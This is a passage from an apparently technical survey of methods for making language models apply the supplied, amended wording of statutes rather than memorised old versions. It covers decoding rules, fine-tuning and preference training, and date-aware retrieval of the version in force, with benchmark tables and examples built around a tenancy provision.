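The next table compares the methods on questions with swapped names and numbers. AdaCAD is an earlier method that also adjusts α, using only the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

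| Model and method | Faithfulness to the document | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary decoding | 69.1% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, context-aware decoding | 78.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, AdaCAD | 81.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, FIDES | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, ordinary decoding | 73.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, context-aware decoding | 83.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, AdaCAD | 86.8% | 43.1% |
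| Llama 3 70B, FIDES | 92.5% | 51.4% |

Context-aware decoding made both models more faithful but less accurate, while FIDES improved both scores. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues define faithfulness as exact matches on questions with a document, and accuracy as exact matches on all questions. The two scores should therefore be equal on a set of 400 questions that all had documents, but FIDES scored 87.7% on faithfulness and 42.9% on accuracy. The faithfulness score may accept looser matches, in which case some of the lost accuracy could come from how the model phrased its answers.

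Most sections a lawyer supplies will not have changed since the model was trained, so a remedy must also not make answers worse when the supplied text agrees with what the model learned. On such questions, context-aware decoding lowered the exact-match accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 74.5% to 66.8%, whereas FIDES raised it to 80.6%. Both methods take about twice as long as ordinary decoding because they run the model twice.

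These decoders also follow a wrong document more closely. *Don't Pick a Winner* examined 267 cases in which Llama 3.1 8B's own answer was right but the supplied information was false. The model answered wrongly in 19.9% of them with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. With correct information, AdaCAD did best of the methods tested. Its α, which depends on how much the model and the document disagree, was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367), so the size of a disagreement does not show which source to trust. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also criticises these methods for assuming that the document is reliable. If a user pastes in a repealed section by mistake, these decoders would make the wrong answer more likely.

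### Finding the conflicting facts first

Zhang and colleagues developed FaithfulRAG after noticing that existing fixes replaced one kind of error with another. The table shows how often small open models answered from memory or misread the document when tested on two sets of questions with altered facts.

| Remedy | First set: from memory / misread | Second set: from memory / misread |
|---|---|---|
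| None | 13.6% / 5.2% | 16.4% / 7.1% |
| Prompting | 9.0% / 6.4% | 9.0% / 14.1% |
| Decoding | 7.3% / 14.3% | 9.0% / 16.4% |

Prompting reduced the total of the two kinds of error from 18.8% to 15.4% on the first set, but only from 23.5% to 23.1% on the second. Decoding increased the total on both, to 21.6% and 25.4%. In a legal test that reported only the memorisation ratio, all four results would look like improvements.

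FaithfulRAG tries to avoid the misreadings by making the model write out what it believes before it answers:

1. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question.
2. It writes a short passage on these points from memory, and then breaks the passage into single facts.
3. A program splits the supplied document into pieces and finds those closest in meaning to the remembered facts.
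4. The model drafts an answer from these pieces and judges whether they are sufficient. If not, it adds material from the full document.
5. It reasons step by step to a final answer.

For section 574b, the model might write that a tenant must object in writing. The program would then pick out the sentence on the form of the objection, and the model would read "in text form" without the rest of the section.

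FaithfulRAG raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.8% to 79.9% on the first set and from 69.5% to 86.3% on the second. The best of the prompting and decoding methods reached 72.6% and 73.4% with that model. With Qwen2.5 7B, however, FaithfulRAG did slightly worse on the first set than adding "based on the given text" did (78.0% against 78.7%).

Other tests were less encouraging. *Don't Pick a Winner* scored methods by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithfulRAG scored 74.6 and a plain prompt scored 75.3 on the unaltered documents in ClashEval, a set of questions with web documents. FaithfulRAG may therefore help only when a document contradicts the model's memory.

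Step 3 should be easier with statutes because the rule the model remembers will closely resemble its replacement. But if the prompt contains both versions, the old one will match the model's memory best. The search could also miss a definition or transitional provision elsewhere in the act because the model's remembered facts do not include it.

### Tests on legal text

No study seems to have tested these remedies on amended statutes by comparing the old and new wording. *Don't Pick a Winner* ran its comparison methods, including FaithfulRAG, on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, but those questions were not about amendments. For statutes in general, the paper recommends treating the supplied text as at least 90% likely to be right.

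*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on decoding. It tested context-aware decoding and AdaCAD with two 7-billion-parameter models on contracts, Australian law, financial regulations, and European and US court decisions. An automatic measure scored how well each answer agreed with the supplied passages. For Mistral 7B, context-aware decoding raised this score from 76.3 to 79.6 on contracts, where the answers are short extracts, but lowered it from 90.8 to 89.7 on financial regulations. On US cases, where the model had to write a longer analysis that is much closer to a legal opinion than the contract extracts are, the score fell from 74.0 to 66.4.

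Santosh and colleagues' own method, CoCoLex, encourages the model to copy. At each step it mixes the model's probabilities for the next word with probabilities based on similar places in the supplied text:

final probability = c × model's probability + (1 − c) × copying probability

The weight c rises with the model's confidence. CoCoLex scored 96.0 on the financial regulations and 79.5 on the US cases. A legal expert rated each method's answers to 25 questions about European human rights judgments and also preferred CoCoLex. Its answers averaged 4.44 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.24 for ordinary decoding and 3.84 for AdaCAD.

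Copying suits statutes because their exact words matter, but CoCoLex's confidence weight could be a drawback after an amendment. A model that has seen the old section hundreds of times may be very confident about the old word, and CoCoLex would then copy least where copying is most needed. FIDES has a related weakness. If the model overlooks the amended word, the two runs will differ little at that point and α will stay low.

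### Access to token scores

Context-aware decoding needs the scores of the candidate tokens in both runs, and it has to change the choice of token before the model continues. FIDES and CoCoLex also read the model's internal states. All this is possible with an open model, but the provider of a closed model may return scores for only a few likely tokens, or none. The server can also limit what is possible with an open model. *Don't Pick a Winner* ran the decoding methods only on Llama, and had to use the 100 most likely tokens at each step to calculate AdaCAD's α for Qwen.

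Prompts work with any model. So does FaithfulRAG, which needs only several extra prompts and a separate program to compare pieces of text. A lawyer using a commercial model can use only these two remedies, unless the provider builds a decoding rule into its service.

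## Fine-tuning models to follow the supplied version

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts. A developer can use it to teach the model new law, or to train the model to use whatever section is in the prompt, even if that section contradicts what it learned earlier.

*LegalOne* (2026), which describes the Chinese legal model of that name, shows the first use. In one of its training tasks, the model completes a provision from the statute's name or the article number. A developer has to repeat such training after each amendment, and in LeKUBE, models that could recite a new article often failed to apply it. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) offers a useful way to measure whether new law has displaced the old. It teaches a model the eviction law of "New Cambria", an invented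 state whose statutes copy real American ones but contain different values. It then compares the probabilities the model gives to the taught value and the real one.

A model trained for the second use would not need retraining when a legislature amends a statute. It could also apply a repealed version to old facts if the prompt contained that version.

### Fine-tuning on BLT

Blair-Stanek and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 of BLT's training prompts and their correct answers, across the benchmark's 11 tasks. The model's score on copying amended federal law rose from 56 to 100 out of 100.

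The original model had not shown memory override, since none of its 44 wrong answers was the unamended text, so this result does not show that fine-tuning cures the problem. The original model also failed on 48 of 100 unedited passages, and training raised its score on those to 100 as well. Training evidently taught the model to find the right subsection and copy it exactly. GPT-4-turbo would have been a better subject for an experiment on memory, because it returned the old wording in 4.4% of the larger run.

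The same program also generated the training and test prompts, with the same question wording and the same five kinds of edit. A perfect score therefore shows only that the model mastered this exercise. To check whether it had learned something more general, the researchers could have left one kind of edit, such as swapping "shall" and "may", out of training and tested the model on it.

A harder task had 276 questions on whether a statement about a taxpayer follows from the supplied tax sections. The fine-tuned model answered 168 correctly (60.9%), compared with 150 (54.3%) before fine-tuning. The difference could be chance (p is about 0.12 if the two runs count as independent samples). The tax sections were unamended, so the prompt and the model's memory agreed. The same fine-tuning made the model worse at applying nonsense statutes, so the evidence that practice in copying helps with application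 is mixed.

### Training on false documents

An example in which the document agrees with the model's memory can't teach the model which to prefer, because both lead to the same answer. Developers therefore train on counterfactual documents, in which a fact has been changed, and treat the document's version as correct. In ordinary fine-tuning, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log(probability of the document's answer)

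If the model gives that answer a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 80% it is 0.22.

Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated T5's reliance on memory this way, and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a newer dataset of passages with swapped names for the same purpose. Results on later models vary. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned four open models on answers that followed false passages, and the share of such answers in its tests rose by at most about 2 percentage points. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 examples, only some of them counterfactual, and raised Llama 3 8B's score on the same benchmark from 58.2% to 70.3%. Bi and colleagues argue that a model learns more when it also sees the answer to avoid.

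### A training pair from section 574b

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The change to section 574b could provide this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Supplied text | The tenant must declare the objection in text form. Text form means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. |
| Question | A tenant received notice on 10 February 2025 and objected on 20 February in an email giving the tenant's name. Does the objection have the right form? |
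| Preferred answer | Yes. The section requires text form, and the email meets that requirement. |
| Rejected answer | No. The tenant has to object in writing, which means a letter signed by hand. |

A model that had memorised the old rule would give the rejected answer. But a model trained on this pair often enough might memorise the new rule instead, and then it would get an email from November 2024 wrong even with the old section in the prompt. A second pair should therefore supply the old wording and the earlier date, with "no" as the preferred answer.

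Invented deadlines make this kind of memorisation even harder. A developer could write versions of the section with deadlines of three, four and five months and ask about the same objection each time, so that no single remembered deadline would fit every version. The set also needs amendments that make the law stricter as well as looser, or the model could do well by approving everything.

### Preference training

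Bi and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind, though about general facts, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each answer, DPO compares the model's current probability with the one it gave before training:

gain = log(current probability / original probability)

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the model initially gives the preferred answer a probability of 20% and the rejected one 60%. Both gains are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 40% and 30%, the gains are 0.69 and −0.69, and with β at 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

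The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. A third answer that is also wrong can then become more likely.

The training and test questions came from ConFiQA, a benchmark that Bi and colleagues built from facts about well-known subjects in Wikidata. GPT-4 wrote a passage around each true fact, and a program replaced the key name with another. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model that follows the passages answers Komšić, while one that relies on memory answers Charles III.

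The table gives percentages before and after DPO.

| Model | One altered fact: document's answer | One altered fact: memorisation ratio | Several altered facts: document's answer | Several altered facts: memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 29.4 → 3.5 | 38.8 → 52.7 | 38.5 → 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 55.3 → 15.4 | 21.7 → 48.9 | 60.7 → 28.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 14.1 → 46.7 | 67.9 → 28.1 |
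| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 65.4 → 13.5 | 10.0 → 54.9 | 81.4 → 27.9 |

Bi and colleagues report improvements of 35% to 280% relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the average gain over ConFiQA's three question sets is still large, ranging from about 18 for Llama 2 to 45 for Qwen2.

The questions with several altered facts are closer to legal work because the model has to connect one statement to the next. On these questions, the trained models gave the document's answer only about half the time, and 24% to 35% of their answers matched neither the document nor the original fact. For Llama 2, a prompt combining "Bob's opinion" with an instruction did almost as well as training (50.7% compared with 52.7%).

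As with BLT, a single generator produced both the training and test questions. Bi and colleagues also tested the models on Natural Questions passages with swapped names, and fine-tuning helped there too. The memorisation ratio of Llama 3 8B fell from 53.4% to 7.9%.

*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) is a related method that trains the model's internal representations instead of comparing answer probabilities. It pulls the representations of faithful answers together and pushes those of unfaithful answers away. With Llama 3 8B, this improved recall of facts from the context by 6.2% over the best competing method.

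### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. CANOE, the method of Si and colleagues, gives up to three points per answer:

- one if the short answer exactly matches the one in the document
- one if the model can still get the short answer right when its own longer explanation replaces the document
- one if the output has the required format

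The model writes several answers to each question. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four well-formatted answers about the tenant's email. Two correctly explain that the email is valid and earn 3 points each. The other two say it needs a signature and earn 1 point each. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each incorrect one. Further terms limit how much the model can change in a single step and over the whole of training.

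If all four answers say a signature is required, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The title of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this limit in general terms. The method might therefore work worst on provisions where the model has learned the old rule most firmly, whereas a DPO pair contains the right answer even if the model would never have written it.

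Si and colleagues generated 10,000 questions from Wikidata facts. Some of the accompanying texts state the answer plainly, some require up to four steps of reasoning, some combine several unrelated passages, and some are counterfactual. The table gives the percentage of replies from four versions of Llama 3 8B that contained the right answer or, for FaithEval, chose the right option. Si and colleagues ran all three kinds of training.

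| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false passages) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Natural Questions with swapped names | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| FaithEval (false passages, multiple choice) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| FollowRAG (real questions, retrieved passages) | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |

Context-DPO made the model better at following false passages in the first two tests but considerably worse in the third, apparently because the question format changed to choosing from a list of options. CANOE improved the model on all four tests, probably partly because its training questions were more varied.

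CANOE's headline average gain of 22.6 points over 11 tasks relies on scoring short answers by exact match, which rewards brevity as well as faithfulness. On one set of unaltered passages, the original Llama scored 11.4% by exact match but 59.3% if the answer could appear anywhere in its reply. The average gain is 16.2 points by the more lenient count.

Si and colleagues also repeated the training with factual examples in place of the counterfactual ones. Average accuracy on the short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, but the original model had scored 51.9%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on counterfactual examples. When they rewarded only short answers, the model began to copy fragments of the passage even when asked for a full explanation. A developer who trained a legal model just to quote deadlines could run into the same problem.

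*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) lists five other papers on reinforcement learning for faithfulness and still describes knowledge conflict as an open problem. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to search for law, as in LegalSearch-R1, but that is a different skill from following a section already in the prompt.

Newer commercial models may have less to gain from fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the document's answer for only 47.5% of the FaithEval questions with false passages, while GPT-5.5 accepted 98.4% of the one-sentence false claims in Jeripity Venkata's test. The tests differ, so the improvement could be smaller than these figures suggest.

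### What the training can damage

Training a model to rely less on its memory could make it lose knowledge. Bi and colleagues tested this without supplying documents, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The largest drop on any of its three measures was about 2 points, and some scores rose slightly. Si and colleagues found that CANOE also preserved accuracy on general questions asked without a passage. Neither test covers law, where a model may need to recall a definition or transitional provision that the user left out of the prompt.

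Damage to other skills can be much larger. Ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's score on real questions with retrieved passages from 44.8% to 21.0%, although the training was meant to improve its use of documents.

Greater trust in false documents is harder to distinguish from success, because ConFiQA scores it as correct. DPO raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B accepted the single altered fact from 35.8% to 69.7%. Neither Bi and colleagues nor Si and colleagues tested whether their trained models could still reject a document when the prompt gave them a reason to. The altered EU acts would be a suitable test, since GPT-OSS 120B already followed most of them without special training.

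A developer could add training pairs in which the supplied section is marked as an unofficial copy that differs from the official text. The preferred answer would explain what the copy says without treating it as law. Mixing these with the ordinary pairs might teach the model to use evidence about the source, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tries this with statutes.

Later training can also undo the effect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which instruction tuning reduced a model's reliance on the context when the context conflicted with what the model had already learned. It also cites Jang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns. A developer should therefore repeat the conflict tests on the finished model.

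### Whether the gains extend to statutes

No study seems to have trained a model to prefer a statute's supplied wording over its memorised wording and then tested the model by having it apply unseen amendments to cases. BLT's fine-tuning included edited statutes, but only for copying tasks.

The closest experiment uses Bangladeshi law. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on questions that each came with the section needed to answer them. They then wrote 150 new multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them, both without any legal text and with the governing section alongside four others from the same act. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four orders of the options.

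The middle column of the table shows accuracy with no law in the prompt. The last column shows how many percentage points the supplied law added to accuracy. Both columns give figures before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy with no law | Gain from supplied law |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29% → 45% | −1 → −3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 39% → 52% | 19 → 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% → 54% | 17 → 16 |
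| Qwen3.5 2B | 57% → 60% | 19 → 18 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70% → 59% | 15 → 20 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77% → 69% | 17 → 22 |

Mahadi and colleagues found no detectable increase in reliance on the governing section. Gemma and the largest Qwen appeared to improve because they got worse without the law in the prompt. With the law, they also scored slightly lower than before.

The training may have failed to increase reliance because it never made the supplied law conflict with the model's memory. All the sections were real and unaltered, so a model could often reach the right answer without using them. The result shows that putting statutes in the training prompts is not enough by itself, but it does not show whether counterfactual statutes would work.

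The scoring method can also exaggerate progress. On bar exam questions, one fine-tuned model seemed to improve by 50 percentage points when a program accepted only answers in a set format. When Mahadi and colleagues read the model's preferred option directly from the scores it gave the options, the improvement was 3 points, and the other 47 came from learning the format.

A companion paper from July with the same main title, *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), reports that such training helped most where the original model was weakest and did not improve a model with 4 billion weights overall. *GRACE* (2026) uses a similar design for Canadian law and keeps whole acts out of the training set, so that a model can't do well just by remembering an act it was trained on. A test on amendments should also keep whole acts out of training.

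Gains on statutes may well be smaller than on ConFiQA, because an amended word is easier to miss than a swapped name and DPO left many errors on multi-step questions. A convincing experiment would train a model on invented amendments to one code and test it on real amendments to another, asking each question with the old text, with the new text and with no text in the prompt.

### Turning each document into a module

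Another approach, called parametric RAG, stores each supplied document in the weights of a small add-on module. Developers train these modules in advance and plug in the relevant ones only for the question at hand, leaving the model's original weights unchanged. For a statute, a developer could in principle keep one module per dated version.

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 600 questions about news from 2025, which the models could not have learned in training. Qwen2.5 7B answered 15.8% correctly with no help, 20.3% with the modules alone, 69.8% with the article text in the prompt and 77.2% with both. The combination also gave the best results on ConFiQA, so the modules seem to help a model follow text in its prompt.

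The loss of detail is a serious drawback for amended law. Tang and colleagues compared modules made from passages of the same article with modules from unrelated articles, and found that the similarity scores overlapped heavily. If modules for different topics are hard to tell apart, the modules for two versions of section 574b that differ by a word or two may be almost identical.

The modules also need a lot of storage. Each module for Qwen2.5 1.5B takes 6.73 megabytes, however short the document, so one for each of the 64,849 entries in CLAW's collection of Chinese statutes would take about 436 gigabytes. A developer who switched to a different model would have to retrain them all.

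### Training on law in date order

Models can also learn from legal texts in the order they appeared. This updates the model's memory, so it could reduce recall of outdated law, but it doesn't teach the model to follow a supplied section.

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) applied the idea to classifiers, which assign labels to a text instead of writing answers. The classifiers labelled British and EU legislation by topic, and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a case or had been violated. The researchers first trained one set of models on the older half of the training documents and another on the newer half. The models trained on the newer half did better on later documents in all six datasets, though models trained on all the data did better still.

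ChronosLex therefore trains on all the documents, but one period at a time, ending with the most recent. This worked better than training on shuffled documents on three of the six datasets when the researchers tested on one fixed later period, and on two when they tested on a series of periods. On the other datasets, the models adapted too closely to recent documents. Adding techniques against forgetting, such as mixing in older examples or limiting changes to important weights, improved most results. For classifying British legislation by broad topic, for example, the average score across labels rose from 75.0 with shuffled training to 78.7 with training in date order and 80.6 with add-on modules.

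Santosh and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, extended this to a model that writes text, the small and old GPT-2 medium. It read judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice in date order, as follows:

1. The model starts with one add-on module and trains only that module.
2. It tracks how well it predicts each new judgment.
3. When its predictions suddenly get worse, it freezes the current module and starts a new one from a copy.
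4. To continue a new text, it blends the modules, giving more weight to those trained on similar texts.

The evaluation used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. On the human rights judgments, ordinary training in date order scored 3.22, a single module 2.53 and LexTempus 2.46. Retraining the whole model with a selection of older judgments mixed in scored 2.45. LexTempus nearly matched this result while training less than 1% as many weights, but it was only slightly better than a single module.

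Santosh and Vuong argue that mixing in old judgments can also lead a model to rely on superseded law. In a case about the legal recognition of a transgender person, LexTempus relied on a 2002 judgment that had changed the court's position, while the model retrained with older cases cited one from 1990. They give one other example but no error rate. The case in the first example was decided in 2007, so its judgment may also have been in the training data. On 750 later judgments, the retrained model scored higher than LexTempus (69.5 against 65.3) on an automatic measure of how factually consistent the generated paragraphs were with the real ones.

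LexTempus has separate modules for different periods of case law, but it chooses between them by text similarity, not by the date of the facts. A question about a guarantee from 2016 could resemble recent cases more than old ones. A system for statutes would have to identify the governing version first and then load that version's module.

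## Retrieving the version in force on a given date

Training a model to follow its prompt helps only if the prompt contains the right law. When a tenant asks about an email objection, a retrieval system has to recognize that section 574b is relevant, identify the date that counts, pick the wording in force on that date and copy it into the prompt. Somebody must already have worked every amendment into the stored text. A mistake at any step means the model receives the wrong provision or none.

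### Why similarity search can't tell versions apart

Many retrieval systems search by meaning. They turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

Embedding search is good at finding the right subject but poor at finding the right version. Two versions of section 574b that differ by a word or two have almost the same embedding, so a question about objecting to a notice is about equally close to both, and a tiny difference unrelated to dates decides which ranks first. Adding the year to the question helps little, because a section rarely states the years in which it was in force.

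*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes this problem in French tax law. Article 219 of the tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, with little else changing. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions. A search that returns the five closest passages could return five versions of one article and omit another article that the answer needs.

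The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. *NitiBench+*, the Thai benchmark, measured the distance between two versions by comparing their three-character sequences:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both versions / sequences in either version)

The distance between two texts ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no sequence in common. Changes of phrasing alone did not lower models' scores, however large they were, but changes to the rule lowered scores by 0.21 points out of 10 even when the distance was below the median. In one case, section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act had protected good-faith buyers against "the two preceding sections". Since 1999 it has mentioned only section 115, so these buyers are no longer protected against section 114.

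Searching by article number doesn't solve the problem either, because articles can be renumbered, as seen in CLAW. Vietnam replaced its 2012 Labour Code with a new one in 2019. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compared the 178 article numbers found in both and judged that 155 of them (87%) now have largely different text. For example, Article 111 used to cover annual leave and now covers weekly breaks.

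### Finding the article first and the version second

Cymbler and colleagues avoid the problem by using similarity only to find the article. Their index holds up to three versions of each article: the earliest, a middle one and the latest. A search by meaning and by matching words picks five articles. For each one, the system looks up the version in force on the date in the question and puts it in the prompt.

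One study tested 11 models on 209 questions about amounts and rates that had since changed. A program checked whether each answer gave the right article and the exact figure.

| What the model received | Right answers, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| No legal text | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% |

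The first two rows are low by design. Cymbler and colleagues dropped any question that a model answered from memory in one of four attempts, and the answers to all but one of the remaining questions no longer appeared in the current text. The results therefore do not measure how often an ordinary legal search fails, but they show that comparing dates is enough to select the correct version once a system has found the right article.

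Finding the article was unusually easy in this test, because 84% of the questions contained its number. The questions in *NitiBench+* describe the facts of a court case instead. When 13 open-weight models could search only the law in force on the day of the decision, the search found 48% of the sections the court had relied on, compared with 40% when they searched current law. Limiting the search this way raised scores by 0.47 points on repealed law and 0.11 on amended law. Putting the right sections in the prompt, in place of the current text, raised scores by 0.79 and 0.25 points respectively.

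Some of the weaker models hardly used the search tool, so the date filter could not help them. The best commercial models lost little by having to search, with the top five scoring within 0.4 points of their scores when given the court's sections.

Sometimes the current version is enough even for a question about the past. Germany's rules on the minimum number of certain operations a hospital must perform still list the minimums for earlier years, such as 10 complex pancreatic operations in 2022 and 2023, and 15 in 2024. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found that programs a model wrote from the current rules did as well as those it wrote from the historical ones. However, the model seemed to know the minimums already, so this result is weak evidence about retrieval.

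### Valid time and transaction time

A system that stores dated versions must distinguish two kinds of date. De Martim explains that valid time is the period in which a norm has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official system recorded it. The two differ whenever a legislature passes a law in advance or backdates it.

Section 574b is a simple example because the amendment passed in 2024 and took effect in 2025. Suppose a database records each change on the day the gazette publishes it. It would then hold these two versions:

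| Form of the objection | Valid time | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | Until 31 December 2024 | Before 2024 |
| In text form | From 1 January 2025 | 29 October 2024 |

Until 29 October 2024, the first version had no end date. The next table shows what the database returns for three dates, using its records as of 1 October 2024 and as of 20 November 2024.

| Date asked about | Records on 1 October 2024 | Records on 20 November 2024 |
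|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | In writing | In writing |
| 20 November 2024 | In writing | In writing |
| 20 February 2025 | In writing | In text form |

The answer for February 2025 changes because the gazette published the amendment between the two sets of records. The answer for 20 November 2024 does not change, although the new wording was already in the database by then. A system that took the most recently recorded version would tell the tenant six weeks too early that an email was enough. Cymbler and colleagues call this error future-law leakage, but none of their 209 questions tests for it.

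Backdated laws make the distinction more important. One change in the same German act was published in October 2024 but applied from 1 January 2024. For a question about 1 July 2024, records from that July give the old rule and records from November give the new one. A lawyer needs the July records to check whether advice given in July was reasonable at the time, and the later ones to work out what the client now owes.

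The database can also store the period in which each version applies. But a single pair of dates can't express a rule that treats old and new commercial leases differently, so the model's input still needs to include the transitional provision.

### Versions linked to the acts that changed them

According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, legal informatics has modelled successive versions of statutes since at least 2002. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) proposes storing the law as a graph of linked records for use with language models. Each provision has a permanent identifier and a separate record for every version. Each version's record contains its dates, a link to the act that produced it and, if it has ended, a link to the act that ended it. An amendment ends one version and produces another.

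When a legislature amends one paragraph, the system creates new versions only of that paragraph and the units that contain it. The neighbouring paragraphs keep their existing records. This saves space and reduces the number of near-identical copies in the search index.

The model does not write its own database queries, since it could easily forget the date. It has to use a fixed set of operations. For the tenant's email of 20 November 2024, they could run as follows:

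1. The model plans the search and asks for provisions on objecting to the termination of a lease.
2. A similarity search returns several candidates with scores, and the model chooses section 574b.
3. The model asks for the version of that section valid on 20 November 2024.
4. The system compares the dates and returns the old version.
5. The model asks for the surrounding provisions and the act that later ended this version.
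6. It writes an answer from the text it has received.

Errors can occur in steps 1, 2 and 6. Steps 3 to 5 always give the same result for the same section, date and records. The system logs each step, so a reviewer can see whether an error came from choosing the wrong section, asking for the wrong date or misreading the right text.

De Martim presents this as a specification and reports no test of whether it improves answers. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a later survey, doesn't compare systems on a benchmark either. Cymbler and colleagues reached 98.3% with dated versions and no graph, so the links to amending acts may add nothing for questions about a single figure on a single date. The links should matter more for questions like what a section required before a particular act changed it, which a table of dates alone can't answer.

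### Training a search agent to use dates

A date filter works only if the system has a date to filter by. *LegalSearch-R1*, which Fan and colleagues released in May 2026, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search Chinese law. It can search the web, open web pages and query a local store of all past versions of 16 major statutes.

When the agent queries the local store, a second language model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms from the query. The store discards versions that were not in force on those dates and ranks the rest in three ways: by keywords, by meaning and by a standard word-matching formula. It then combines the rankings:

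score = 3 / (60 + keyword rank) + 2 / (60 + meaning rank) + 1 / (60 + word-matching rank)

The ranking does not affect which period the results come from. If the agent leaves the date out of its query, the filter cannot select results by date.

The training set has 3,584 questions in seven tasks. One task is naming the charge in a criminal case, and another is the recitation test that law students prepared on 13 amended versions of Chinese law from 2000 to 2025.

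An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and follows the required format, which includes writing a plan first, and 0 otherwise. A recitation counts as right if it scores at least 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of overlap with the official text. Mentioning a date in a search earns no reward of its own, so the agent can learn to do it only because dated searches lead to right answers more often. An additional term strengthens the training signal at points where the model's choice of words was uncertain, which Fan and colleagues expect to include decisions about dates.

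The table compares the agent with three other models. DeepPlanner is a web search agent built on the same base model and trained on the same legal questions. The base model and DeepSeek V3.2 answered from memory. The third column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the recitation task.

| Model | Seven familiar tasks | Six familiar tasks, no recitation | Six unfamiliar exams |
|---|---|---|---|
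| LegalSearch-R1 | 55.9 | 49.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepPlanner | 39.2 | 36.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base model) | 33.9 | 33.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 66.4 |

LegalSearch-R1 scored much higher than its base model, including on types of exam it had not trained on. Its lead over the much larger DeepSeek comes almost entirely from recitation, where it scored 96.7 and DeepSeek scored 63.3. An agent that can look up the article in a dated store should do well at recitation, so the result mainly shows that the store works. Three quarters of the exam questions mention a year, but the law may not have changed since then, so the exam scores are weak evidence of whether the agent can choose the right version.

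Fan and colleagues also counted searches that mention a date. LegalSearch-R1 made 502 on the familiar tasks and 537 on the exams, while the other search agents made between 97 and 227. The paper claims that LegalSearch-R1 leads by 57.7% to 80.3% in "temporal consistency". This range seems to come from the search counts, since 227 is 57.7% less than 537. If so, it measures how often an agent mentioned a date, not how often it used the right version. An agent that searches more will also tend to mention more dates.

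Without the local store, the average reward at the end of training was 0.469 instead of 0.561. No run used the store without its date filter, so the filter's own contribution is unknown. In the paper's worked example, about three wills made between 2001 and 2004, the agent included "2004" in its query, but the store still returned the Civil Code's rule from 2021 alongside the old Succession Law. The agent had to choose between the versions itself, and it correctly applied the old law.

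### Building the dated text

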